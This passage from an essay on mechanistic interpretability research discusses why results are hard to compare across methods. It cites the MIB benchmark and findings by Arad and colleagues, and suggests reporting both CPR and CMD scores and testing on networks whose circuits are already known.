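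Even with better institutions, results that can't be compared would be the most persistent symptom of fragmentation. MIB comes close to what such institutions would provide, with public models, common data, free code and a leaderboard open to anyone. Arad and colleagues still found no clear winner there, because the best method depended on the score. Researchers could remove some of the confusion by always reporting both CPR and CMD, along with results on networks whose circuits they already know. To choose between two explanations that pass every test, they would need a better test or a reason to prefer one explanation. Better institutions can give them more time and more models for that search but can't guarantee that it will succeed.
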